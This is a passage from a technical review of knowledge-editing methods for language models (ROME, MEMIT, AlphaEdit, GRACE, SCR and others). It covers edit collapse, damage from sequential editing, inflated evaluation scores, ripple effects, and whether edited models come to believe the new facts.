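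The gap is real, but its cause is less clear. ROME searches for a value that makes the new answer highly probable, which may produce a stronger signal than training does. Or "Germany" may surface earlier than "South Africa" in general, with or without an edit. Two further traces would help to separate these explanations:

- *Someone who really was born in Germany.* If "Germany" also leads by layer 24 for Albert Einstein, an early lead is not a sign of editing.
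- *An edit that inserts the answer the model already gives.* If "South" leads much earlier after ROME inserts "South Africa", the early lead comes from the editing method and not from the falsehood of the new fact.

The word lists also don't show information that the model hasn't yet turned into an answer. Causal tracing on the Musk prompt pointed to layer 7, more than 30 layers before "Cape" appeared in the lists. The model was probably using information about Musk's birthplace long before that information resembled a word for South Africa.

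Benz and colleagues also edited a second model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, changing the capital of Madagascar to Berlin at layer 5. "Berlin" became the top prediction at layer 23 of 32, proportionally much later than "Germany" did. They don't report where the original capital appeared, so this example can't show whether the edited answer appeared early.

### An edit that wrecks the model

Some single ROME edits ruin a model's ability to produce any sensible text. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) counted a perplexity above 1,000 as collapse and found that single edits caused it in all three models it tested. Later work traced most cases in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J to subjects that are a single token at the very start of the prompt. Benz and colleagues tried this on three new edits to GPT-2 XL:

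| Prompt and new answer | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Sri Lanka is located to the south of", Australia | Several tokens, at the start | Normal |
| "The capital of Germany is", Paris | One token, in the middle | Normal |
| "China is located on the continent of", Antarctica | One token, at the start | Perplexity rises about fifty-fold |

The cause is a mismatch between ROME's published formula and its original code, which Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, and Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, found independently. The formula uses one key throughout, the subject's average key $\bar k$ after various random texts. In two places, the code instead used $k_u$, the subject's key with no added text before the prompt:

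$$\hat W - W = \frac{(v_* - Wk_u)\,(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top}{(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top k_u}$$

When $\bar k$ appears in both places, the denominator is a kind of squared length and is always positive. If the two keys differ, it measures how well they align and can come close to zero.

For most subjects the two keys are similar, so the mistake does little harm. The first token in a prompt is an exception, because a left-to-right model can't add information from any other token to it. In GPT-2 XL's edited layer, the keys of first tokens are on average 0.58 from their common centre, compared with 13.9 for later tokens. "China" at the start of a prompt therefore has almost the same key as any other first word, and a very different key from "China" later in a sentence.

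In the cases that collapsed, Yang and colleagues measured an average denominator of 0.04, compared with 9.60 in normal cases. The same denominator sets the trigger strength, which is the share of the correction that each key receives. Dividing by 0.04 instead of 9.60 makes every share 240 times as large. An unrelated key that should receive 1% of the correction would receive 2.4 times the full correction, so the edit disrupts text unrelated to its subject. Perplexity among these edited models reached 26,085, compared with 69 for the original model and at most 74 after normal edits.

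Using the average key throughout prevents the collapse. KnowledgeDebugger includes this corrected version, called r-ROME, and the China edit gave normal readings with it. But Yang and colleagues found that this correction often stops the edit from working. In GPT-2 XL, the edit succeeded in only 5% of the cases that had previously collapsed, because the test prompts still began with the subject, which produced the unusual first-token key. Adding random text before the prompt raised the success rate to 100%, but success on paraphrases reached only 17%.

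If someone using the corrected version sees the model keep its old answer about China, the likelier reason is therefore that the edit never applied to a prompt that begins with "China". The user might instead conclude that the fact is unusually hard to change.

Llama and Mistral models mostly avoid the problem because their software puts a special marker before every prompt, so the subject never comes first. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, these models collapsed too. Llama 2 also collapsed on 21 other facts out of 21,919, all with subjects that end in a full stop. No one has explained why the full stop matters.

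### One fact, several layers

In their third case study, Benz and colleagues used causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL recalls that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The answer depended on the wording:

- "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" gave layer 16.
- "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" gave layer 12.
- "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" gave layer 20.

For the Space Needle, one wording gave layer 18 and two others gave layer 14. "Seattle" appeared among the top ten words by layer 3 when the prompt ended in "downtown", but not when "downtown" came earlier in the sentence. The early "Seattle" was probably a word the model associates with "downtown", so an answer's appearance in the list doesn't show that the model has recalled the fact.

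Benz and colleagues say that the traced layers tended to fall in a similar region and that the variation needs proper study. They see their result as consistent with the finding by Hase and colleagues that tracing doesn't predict where an edit will work. But the two findings are about different things, since a tracing result could be perfectly stable across wordings and still be useless for choosing a layer to edit. Because ROME works at almost any layer, a trace that varies between layers 12 and 20 may do little harm to an edit. The variation matters more to someone who wants to say where the model stores the fact.

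Larger studies support the idea that the location depends on the wording. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, looked for the individual feed-forward units (neurons) that seem to hold a fact. For each fact, they pooled the neurons found for its different wordings and calculated the share that appeared for more than one wording. In Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, 77% of facts had low consistency under each of three search methods, with an average share of about 3%. The exact percentage depends on the cutoff for low consistency, but even for the "consistent" facts the average share was only 16% to 19%.

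They also tested this by erasing the neurons found for one wording of a fact. The erasure carried over to other wordings with a score of 0.30 out of 1 for consistent facts and 0.04 for inconsistent ones. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used causal tracing and similarly found no layer or word position that was consistently important across prompts about the current date.

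When Park and Jo averaged tracing results over many facts, the pattern was much steadier, and two other methods of locating facts agreed with it. These findings are compatible because an average can be stable even when results for individual prompts vary widely. Tracing seems better at identifying a general region of the model than at identifying the layer for one fact in one sentence.

### What a session can establish

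Benz and colleagues designed KnowledgeDebugger for the early stage of research, when people explore single examples before running larger experiments. One example can disprove a universal claim, so the Eiffel Tower prompts are enough to show that tracing doesn't always give the same layer for the same fact. Measuring how often the layer varies, and by how much, would take many facts, with wordings chosen before anyone sees the traces.

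The three case studies also differ in the strength of their evidence. The China edit tested a prediction that earlier researchers had based on hundreds of cases and a known mechanism, so its success on a new example adds some support. The Musk edit didn't test an earlier prediction. It suggests a hypothesis, that edited answers take the lead at an earlier layer than learned ones, which someone could test on a few hundred facts with the controls described above.

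For the brunch message, a user could compare the traces from before and after an edit to "throwing shade" and see at which layer they begin to differ. That could suggest a hypothesis about the classifier, which the user would then have to test on other messages containing the phrase.

*KnowledgeDebugger* says that the tool helps newcomers develop an intuition for editing methods, but the paper includes no user study. All its evidence comes from case studies by the tool's developers.

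### Changing activations instead of weights

A feed-forward block computes $Wk$, the product of its weights $W$ and activations $k$, and KnowledgeDebugger lets a user change either one. Switching a column on or off changes $k$, while editing with ROME changes $W$.

Activation changes are easy to undo because they last only while they are switched on. *EasyEdit2* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the group's first library, which permanently alters the model, with its second, which intervenes only as the model runs. But undoing a weight edit mostly requires keeping a copy of the old weights, which the original EasyEdit has a setting to do. KnowledgeDebugger also lets users turn edits off.

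For probing a model, the more important difference is when each change takes effect. LM-Debugger's switches apply whatever the input is, so the two software columns would stay on even if the next prompt were about the weather. A ROME edit acts mainly on keys that resemble the subject's. Activation changes are therefore well suited to testing whether some part of the original model affects a particular output, and weight edits to testing what else changes when the model gives a different answer about one subject.

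Tools for changing activations are much more common. In *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) list 11 interfaces for inspecting or changing a model's internals. None of them edits weights, and only three are for ordinary users. One newer example is PatchLens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool that lets non-experts copy activations from one prompt into another.

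A reversible change can still be imprecise. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) gave writers sliders with labels such as "Formality" that shift a language model's activations as it writes. The 16 participants generally found the labels accurate. But when asked whether the sliders changed *only* what the labels described, they gave a median rating of 4.5 out of 7, not reliably above the midpoint. DimSteer is a writing tool, but someone probing a model with such a slider would have the same problem as with an edit that also changes other facts.

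In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) studied changing a model's activations as a way to find faults. Eight machine-learning practitioners examined an image classifier that made mistakes because of text written on the image or a person's apparent gender. They first saw which internal components had contributed most to each prediction, then got sliders to suppress or strengthen those components. All eight corrected both kinds of mistake, and six came to base their trust on how the model responded to their changes.

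The study had no comparison group, and the sliders always came second, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The faults were also easy to spot in the images. One participant fixed the text problem on the fourth attempt without identifying either the problem or the component that caused it.

Only one of the eight participants understood that the sliders multiplied a component's activation. Four thought they were adjusting the model's weights, and another thought they were finetuning it. People with these beliefs might expect a correction to last after they close the tool, but the tool leaves the model unchanged.

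## What many edits do to a model

A user studying the brunch message might edit the meaning of "throwing shade", check the label, then edit "drag family" and check again. Unless the user restores the original weights between edits, the second edit changes a model that already contains the first. Researchers call this sequential editing. By the tenth edit, an unexpected answer could come from the latest edit, an earlier one, or damage that has built up.

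*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper by Ren, Song and colleagues, compares the main editing methods after a single edit and after more than a thousand. Some methods ruined the model within 50 edits, while others did not change its original weights at all.

### Where each method puts a new fact

ROME rewrites one matrix so that one key returns exactly the new value. Its successor MEMIT edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers (layers 4 to 8 in Llama 3 with 8 billion weights). In each layer, it looks for the change $\Delta$ to the matrix $W$ that minimises

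$$\sum_{i}\lVert (W+\Delta)k_i - m_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{j}\lVert \Delta k_j\rVert^2$$

The first sum covers the facts to edit, with keys $k_i$ and target values $m_i$. The second covers keys $k_j$ from ordinary text, whose outputs should stay the same. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\Delta = (M - WK)K^\top\left(KK^\top + \lambda K_0K_0^\top\right)^{-1}$$

where $K$ and $M$ collect the edited keys and their targets, and $K_0$ collects the ordinary keys. A larger $\lambda$ protects old outputs better but makes the new facts harder to insert.

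AlphaEdit also rewrites weights, but it tries to leave a chosen set of keys completely unaffected. Before applying an update, it multiplies it by a projection matrix $P$ that removes every direction the protected keys use:

$$PK_0 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad (W+\Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

The two-dimensional example used for ROME shows what this costs. There $W$ was the identity matrix, and the edit changed the value of the key $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$. Suppose we now protect the key $(0.6,0.8)$. The projection removes the part of $(1,0)$ that lies along it and leaves $(0.64,-0.48)$. If we use only this remainder, and ignore a penalty that AlphaEdit adds to keep updates small, the edited matrix is

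$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{0.64}\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.64&-0.48\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0.75\\1&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

The protected key keeps its value exactly, but the unprotected key $(0,1)$ now returns $(0.75,0.25)$. If we also protected $(0,1)$, no direction would be left and the edit would be impossible.

Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025) note in *EvoEdit* that in real models, ordinary keys, typically taken from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, rarely leave any direction completely unused. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as free if the keys use it very little, so its protection is only approximate.

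The other methods leave the original weights alone:

- *WISE* trains a copy of one feed-forward matrix to hold the edits. A routing rule sends a prompt through the copy if the prompt seems to concern an edited fact.
- *GRACE* stores the internal vector that an edit's prompt produces at one layer, along with a replacement for that layer's output. It uses the replacement whenever a later prompt produces a similar enough vector.
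- *In-context editing* states the new fact in the prompt, before the question. The length of the prompt limits how many facts it can handle.
- *SCR* (selective contextual reasoning) stores the new facts as text, retrieves the ones that seem relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt.

### From one edit to more than a thousand

Ren and colleagues took most of their edits, such as "the father of Eteocles was Dagobert", from the ZsRE benchmark. The edited models answered in their own words, and another language model judged whether each answer matched the expected one. This second model agreed with human judgements in 96% of 250 cases.

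For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, these are the shares of edits that held after different numbers of edits:

| Method | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 500 | 1,000 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 80% | 73% | 43% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 79% | 74% | 73% | 75% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 83% | 83% | 83% | 83% | 80% | 74% | 69% |
| WISE | 3% | 4% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Ten ROME edits, which a user could make in an afternoon, already reduced reliability somewhat, and 20 reduced it by almost half. MEMIT lasted much longer here, but the number of edits it can take varies. In another test, Ren and colleagues combined each editor with SCR's retrieval, so the prompt usually contained the relevant new fact. The edited models scored zero after 500 edits with MEMIT and after 100 with ROME. They had lost more than their edits, since they couldn't even repeat an answer from the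 prompt.

The damage is general and also appears in tests of mathematics. Before editing, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason step by step before answering, averaged 53.5% on five sets of maths problems. It scored 50.7% after ten ROME edits and zero after 100, but 53.1% after 100 AlphaEdit edits.

AlphaEdit's edits were narrower than its reliability suggests. These are the four standard measures for Llama 3.1 after all the ZsRE edits:

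| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.70 | 2.40 | 14.26 | 3.68 |
| ROME and MEMIT (same scores) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.49 | 55.50 | 8.38 | 8.56 |
| WISE | 2.84 | 2.46 | 10.30 | 2.35 |
| GRACE | 60.34 | 2.69 | 10.91 | 3.33 |
| SCR | 84.40 | 75.56 | 16.03 | 46.41 |

With AlphaEdit, the model usually gave the new answer but seldom the answers that follow from it (portability is 8.58 in the paper's text). GRACE worked for the original wording but almost never for a paraphrase. WISE kept more of the model's other answers than AlphaEdit did, but inserted almost none of the new ones.

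AlphaEdit's success also depended on the model and settings. Changing one setting from 10 to 1 reduced its reliability on ZsRE from 66.7% to 37.2%. On Llama 2 and Mistral models of similar size, its reliability after sequential editing was close to zero with either value. On a second set of facts, about popular Wikipedia subjects, it scored 30.5% with Llama 3.1, and locality fell from 30.2 to 1.3.

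SCR had the highest reliability, generalisation and portability in all of these comparisons. But SCR works through the prompt, so it can't show how the model would behave if its weights held a different fact.

### Reading locality against the unedited model

Ren and colleagues scored locality by comparing a model's answers to unrelated questions with the answers in the dataset. The unedited model got most of these questions wrong by that standard and scored only 14.26 out of 100. AlphaEdit's score of 8.38 is therefore a loss of about 41%, which is serious but far from the 92% it would be if the unedited model had scored 100. SCR scored higher than the unedited model, which would be impossible if the score measured only how much stayed the same.

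Ren and colleagues also compared the edited models' answers to unrelated questions with the unedited model's. After a single AlphaEdit edit, 20.7% of the answers matched word for word, and after sequential editing 1.3% did. GRACE preserved all the answers. SCR preserved 64.7% with one edit and 46.0% with many, presumably because it sometimes retrieved irrelevant facts.

Exact matching is too strict, because it counts a harmless change of wording as damage. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Wei Liu and colleagues instead check whether both models rank the same token first straight after an unrelated question. They made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 in a single batch, using false statements from CounterFact:

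| Method | Edits that succeeded | Usual locality score | Same top token as the unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 89.3% | 100% |
| MEMIT | 97.4% | 87.7% | 76.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6% | 87.2% | 71.2% |
| WISE | 18.0% | 83.4% | 97.7% |

The usual score measures only whether the model gives the old answer a higher probability than the new one. By that measure, MEMIT and AlphaEdit did almost no harm, but they changed the model's most probable token for about a quarter of unrelated questions. On ZsRE, that token stayed the same for only 46.0% of questions after MEMIT and 32.6% after AlphaEdit.

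The usual scores for ZsRE rose after editing, from 0.2% to 5.1% with MEMIT and 6.8% with AlphaEdit. The edits are very unlikely to have taught the model facts that weren't among them, but they may have made it tend to answer with a bare name, as the dataset does.

### Editing a model that reasons

Reasoning makes edits less dependable even when there are few of them. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ROME averaged 24.75 over the four measures with single edits and 0.25 with sequential edits. AlphaEdit scored 22.35 and 24.16 respectively, and SCR scored 56.59 and 60.19. The unedited model scored 6.47. The test apparently used only 100 facts, so the small rises for AlphaEdit and SCR could be due to chance.

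In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, an edit failed during reasoning. After the edit about Eteocles' father, the model began its reasoning with "Dagobert?", then wrote "Wait, no" and settled on Clovis I, a Frankish king. It had neither kept the new answer nor returned to the correct one, which is Oedipus in Greek myth.

In an explanation session with a reasoning model, it is worth recording both the model's first word and its final answer. A user who read only the first word would think the edit had worked, while one who read only the final answer might think it had never reached the model.

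### Why small changes might spread

Ren and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the damage. They ran 100,000 text samples through each model and recorded the vectors that the feed-forward blocks produced. These vectors vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. Singular value decomposition finds these directions and a number $\sigma_k$ for each. With $n$ samples, the typical variation along direction $k$ is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$.

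If an edit shifts a vector by $c_k$ along that direction, the shift relative to the normal variation is

$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

In layer 30 of Llama 3.1, the largest $\sigma_k$ is 4,922 and the smallest is 0.0000385. The square root of 100,000 is about 316. A shift of 0.01 along the strongest direction therefore gives

$$R = \frac{316 \times 0.01}{4{,}922} \approx 0.0006$$

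while the same shift along the weakest direction gives

$$R = \frac{316 \times 0.01}{0.0000385} \approx 82{,}000$$

A change of the same size can be negligible in one direction and enormous in another. Ren and colleagues suggest that the resulting distortions pass through later layers and disturb unrelated knowledge and reasoning.

The argument rests on three stated assumptions:

- The variation is very uneven, with some directions almost unused.
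- A single edit moves the vectors only slightly, so a linear approximation describes its effect.
- The directions stay roughly the same from edit to edit, so the shifts can add up. If every edit pushed the same way, $R_k$ after $T$ edits would be $T$ times its value after one.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption soon fails. They measured how well the ten strongest directions in layer 30 of Llama 3.1 aligned with those from before editing, where 1 is perfect alignment. With ROME, alignment was 0.97 after ten edits, 0.27 after 20 and 0.005 after 100. ROME's reliability fell sharply over the same range, so the edits disrupted the model's internal geometry at about the time they stopped working.

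There is less evidence that weak directions *cause* the collapse. After one edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, $R_k$ was already above 1 for 4,095 of the 4,096 directions in layer 30, yet about four-fifths of single edits succeeded, so a value above 1 can't be a sign of serious damage. The average $R_k$ after an AlphaEdit edit was 217, but almost all of that comes from a single direction with a value of 886,000. Its $\sigma_k$ is so small that it may partly reflect rounding error.

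The average size of the measured shift was identical to two decimal places for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit at each of the five layers sampled between 10 and 30. These methods calculate their updates differently, so something other than the edits may have contributed to the measurements.

Ren and colleagues found that higher values of $R_k$ were associated with lower reliability, with rank correlations of −0.86 for ROME and −0.96 for MEMIT, but only −0.20 for AlphaEdit. However, anything that grows with the number of edits would also correlate negatively with reliability. They describe their theory as a falsifiable hypothesis, which seems right. A good test would shift vectors along only the weak directions, without making an edit, and check whether the model's answers got worse.

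### How the test changes the score

Many earlier papers reported that editors succeed almost every time. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the difference to how researchers scored the answers. The usual method, teacher forcing, gives the model the correct preceding words at every step.

Suppose the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", but the edited model would answer "Albert Einstein". Under teacher forcing, the model loses a mark for its first word. The test then supplies "Wilhelm", and the model gets credit for continuing with "Conrad" and "Röntgen", so it scores two out of three on a question it would have answered wrongly on its own.

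Wei Liu and colleagues measured how much credit a model can get this way without knowing the facts. On ZsRE questions that the unedited Llama 3 answered differently from the dataset, the model still predicted 37.6% of the tokens in the dataset's answers under teacher forcing.

Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 ordinary questions from three existing datasets, and used editors to insert correct answers that models had got wrong. They then made the test more realistic one step at a time. The figures below are for separate single edits to Llama 3, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it:

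| Change to the test | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Instructions come before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| The model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| A language model judges the answer as a whole | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| The answer runs until the model stops | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

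Teacher forcing inflated ROME's score by about eight points, but cutting off the answer at the correct length inflated it by nearly 23. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept generating text. One repeated Röntgen's name over and over, and another correctly answered "April 1st" but then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd".

The last row may be a little harsh, since a user who sees the right name repeated four times knows what the model answered. But the repetition shows that the edit changed more than the one fact.

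GRACE did far better in Ren and colleagues' test than in this one, probably because it responds only to prompts very close to the one used for the edit, and adding instructions changes the prompt.

Sequential editing did even worse under realistic scoring. After 1,000 edits with ROME or MEMIT, each of three models answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions correctly. When one layer was fine-tuned instead, the models answered between 23% and 53% correctly, but their accuracy on unrelated questions fell to between 0.4% and 20%. MEMIT worked best when all the edits were made in one batch, but no method reached 30% with 1,000 edits to Llama 3, whatever the batch size.

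MEMIT scored 97.4% on 2,000 batch edits in Wei Liu and colleagues' study, where the new answer only had to be more probable than the old one. The questions also differ, but much of the gap between that score and this one probably comes from the different definitions of success.

The choice of score can change which editing method ranks first. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) applied three scores to the same CounterFact edits on GPT-J, made 16 at a time. The in-context method with retrieval adds to the prompt the four stored facts closest to the question.

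| Method | New answer more probable than old | Correct tokens under teacher forcing | Expected answer appears in the model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 86.6% | 31.2% | 46.2% |
| In-context editing | 79.4% | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| In-context editing with retrieval | 80.0% | 36.5% | 50.5% |

MEMIT does best on the first score but worse than both in-context methods on the others. Searching the model's text for the expected answer can also produce false successes. Given "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", an edited model wrote about the Italian Parliament and later mentioned that De Gasperi was born in Rome. The test counted this as a success because the expected answer was "Rome".

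None of these scores can establish whether the model has learned a new fact. Xie, Cao and colleagues report in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* that models with near-perfect scores on the usual measures are still prone to produce the original answer.

### The case for editing weights

Yang and colleagues criticise current weight editing but consider it worth pursuing. They point out that they examined how researchers test editors, not whether prompts work better than editing weights. Ren and colleagues are also critical, but say that they don't reject weight editing entirely and that it may still work under careful constraints or with better regularisation.

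One practical argument for editing is speed. In Ren and colleagues' tests, an AlphaEdit edit took 14 seconds, after which each answer took 0.83 seconds. SCR needed no editing time but took about 1.7 seconds per answer, so editing takes less time overall after roughly 17 answers. The time saved matters for a service with many users but very little for someone probing a model.

Weight edits can also be made to change less of a model's other behaviour. When Wei Liu and colleagues raised MEMIT's $\lambda$ to a hundred times its usual value, the share of unrelated questions with an unchanged top token rose from 76.8% to 95.4%. Fewer edits are likely to succeed at that setting, because a higher $\lambda$ favours preserving existing behaviour over making the edits.

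Newer methods try to repair sequential editing directly. Lyu and colleagues argue that AlphaEdit deteriorates because it calculates its projection once, before the first edit. The projection protects the model's original keys but not the keys of facts edited since. EvoEdit updates the projection after every edit:

$$P_t = P_{t-1} - Q_tQ_t^\top$$

The columns of $Q_t$ are the previously free directions that the latest edit's keys use. Later updates also avoid those directions. Lyu and colleagues report better stability and retention than earlier methods at up to 10,000 edits, and up to 3.5 times the speed.

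This diagnosis is more specific than the one based on $R_k$, and it led to a testable method. But each edit that uses new directions leaves fewer for the next, so the two-dimensional problem above eventually returns. EvoEdit's main results also use the traditional measures of success, which can hide the kinds of failure that Yang and colleagues found.

Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, dismiss locate-then-edit methods as rote memorisation. They instead train a model once to reason step by step from facts that a retrieval system supplies, and they report 89% success on rephrased questions with 20,000 to 30,000 edited facts. After this training, new facts require no further weight changes, but the training itself changes the model, so someone who wants to understand the original would be studying a different model.

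### Keeping observations comparable

For probing, the simplest protection is to keep an untouched copy of the model and make each edit on a fresh copy of it. Each result then concerns the original model plus one edit, so the collapses seen after a thousand edits don't apply.

Restoring an edited model means reloading its saved weights. Using the editor to put the old answer back is a second edit, with its own side effects. Gu, Huang and colleagues warn in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* that repeated edits leave residues in a model's internal states and make its earlier memory harder to recover. Subtracting an early edit's weight change does not fully restore the model either if other edits followed, because the editor calculated the later edits for a model that contained the early one.

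Some questions require two edits at once. For example, the brunch message might pass only if the model has new definitions of both "throwing shade" and "drag family". The user can compare the original model, two models with one edit each, and a model with both. If the editor can handle batches, it should make the two edits together, so that the result doesn't depend on their order.

Even one edit needs a control, because a single AlphaEdit edit changed many unrelated answers. The user could make the same kind of edit to a phrase that has nothing to do with the message, such as "bank holiday", and check whether the label changes, ideally repeating this with several phrases. If the label flips after six of 20 control edits, a flip after the edit to "throwing shade" is weak evidence of how the model interprets that phrase, but it is much stronger evidence if none of the control edits flips the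 label.

As with retraining, the user should also compare the model's probabilities for a set of unrelated messages before and after the edit. One measure of the shift, which Wei Liu and colleagues also use, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

Here $p(w)$ is the original model's probability for an answer $w$ and $q(w)$ is the edited model's. The divergence is zero if the two models give the same probabilities. If the probabilities for "offensive" and "not offensive" go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.04, even though the predicted label is the same. The user can compare the shift on the brunch message with the typical shift on the unrelated ones. If the shifts are similar, the edit has probably disturbed the classifier in general.

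## Whether a model believes an edited fact

An edit to "throwing shade" could pass these checks even if the model has only learned to say "banter" when asked for a definition. Editing a fact to see what a model does next is informative only if the model treats the new fact as true.

Researchers often say that a model believes a fact if it behaves as though the fact were true, including when nobody mentions it.

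### Facts that should change together

If someone's birthplace changes from Leeds to Lyon, their country of birth should become France. Their citizenship and first language probably should change too, and their height should not. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such knock-on changes ripple effects. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, checks six kinds of related facts. For example, an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, leads to these checks:

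- Carminowe's sibling should now be Prince.
- The professions of Prince's siblings should now include Carminowe's.
- The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records should include Carminowe, because Prince founded it.
- The edit should also hold for "Prince Roger Nelson".
- Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sibling.
- Prince's mother should stay the same.

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, models edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy. They almost always answered correctly when a question used another name for the subject, but did much worse on the logical consequences of an edit. GPT-J answered only 5.5% of these questions correctly after ROME edits about popular subjects.

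A prompt that began "Imagine that" and stated the new fact got the best results, beating ROME by 29 points on a LLaMA model. But a good score on ripple effects is not enough to show that a model believes a fact, because the model can work out what would follow from the fact without treating it as true.

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested longer chains. One of their questions asks for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. Two edits change the answer:

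| Link in the chain | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Creator of WALL-E | Andrew Stanton | James Watt (edited) |
| Creator's employer | Pixar | University of Glasgow |
| Employer's headquarters | Emeryville | Beijing (edited) |

The model has to supply the connecting fact from what it learned about Watt before the edit. After ROME edits, GPT-J recalled 88.3% of the edited facts but answered only 7.4% of the chained questions correctly, or 19.9% when it reasoned step by step.

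As a baseline for these figures, GPT-J answered only 40.5% of the chained questions correctly before any edit, even though it could recall every separate fact in them. A wrong answer can therefore mean that the model failed to combine two facts it believes. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests each link separately as well as the whole chain, which helps to distinguish this failure from a failure to believe the edited fact.

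Later benchmarks use harder questions. *COMPKE* (Cheng, Kan and colleagues, 2025) includes facts with several answers, such as the places where a film was shot. If an edit adds San Francisco to the locations of *Christine*, the model's answers should reflect that *Christine* and *Pacific Heights* now share two locations instead of one. MeLLo, a method that stores edits outside the model and breaks questions into steps, scored 39.5% with GPT-4o-mini and 3.8% with a small Qwen model. Evidently, results from the same stored facts can vary widely with how well the model reasons.

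Editing methods can also change connected facts together. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) does this for the edited facts in a chain and reports a 9.4% relative improvement over the best earlier method on 200 MQuAKE examples. Its test counts an answer as correct if the new answer is more probable than the old one, which is weak evidence that the model believes the new fact.

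Writing such questions by hand is slow. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) automate it. A program searches a database for rules that connect facts, and a language model turns the rules into questions. In one example, they change the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian. Since spouses typically share a citizenship, her husband's should then change too.

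The reported scores for these consequences were up to 24 points lower than those for the edited facts. The largest gap came from fine-tuning GPT-2 Large, which scored 24.6 out of 100 on the edited facts and 0.5 on the consequences.

The evidence is weak, however, because many of the edits had failed. On one of the two datasets, the ROME-edited models gave no exact answers, even to questions about the edited facts. Another method scored 1.3 on edited facts and 14.3 on their supposed consequences, which makes little sense if the consequences depended on the edited facts. Some of the consequence questions may not have depended on the edits. For example, one sample question asks for Carl Sagan's occupation, which an edit would not necessarily have changed.

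### When an edit doesn't settle what follows

The rule about spouses is also only a tendency. Hobson's husband could have kept his British citizenship, so a model that doesn't change it has not made a mistake. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that this difficulty is general. Philosophers have debated for decades how a rational person should revise their beliefs after learning something new, and the same problem arises in knowledge editing.

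One of their examples is the claim that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Are they both American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else? Suppose we consider only the first two options and treat the men's nationalities as independent before the edit. If $a$ and $c$ are the model's earlier probabilities that each man is American or Canadian, the probability that both are American becomes

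$$P(\text{both American}\mid\text{compatriots}) = \frac{a_O\,a_T}{a_O\,a_T + c_O\,c_T}$$

If the model was 99.9% sure of each man's real nationality, the answer is 50%. If it was 99.9% sure about Obama but only 99% sure about Trudeau, the answer is 91%. A difference of less than one percentage point in a background belief changes the answer by 41 points, so we can't tell whether the edited model's answer is reasonable without knowing what the model believed before the edit.

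The more radical an edit is, the harder it is to work out what else would be true. An edit saying that the moon is made of cheese doesn't settle whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock, so no one can write an answer key for such a world. Edits also usually come without a source or evidence, so it isn't clear how much weight the model should give them.

Hase and colleagues also question whether a language model has one set of beliefs to edit, because it learned from text by many authors and may imitate different ones in different contexts. If an edit doesn't carry over to related facts, the cause could be the editing method, the model's limited ability to stay consistent, or its imitation of different authors.

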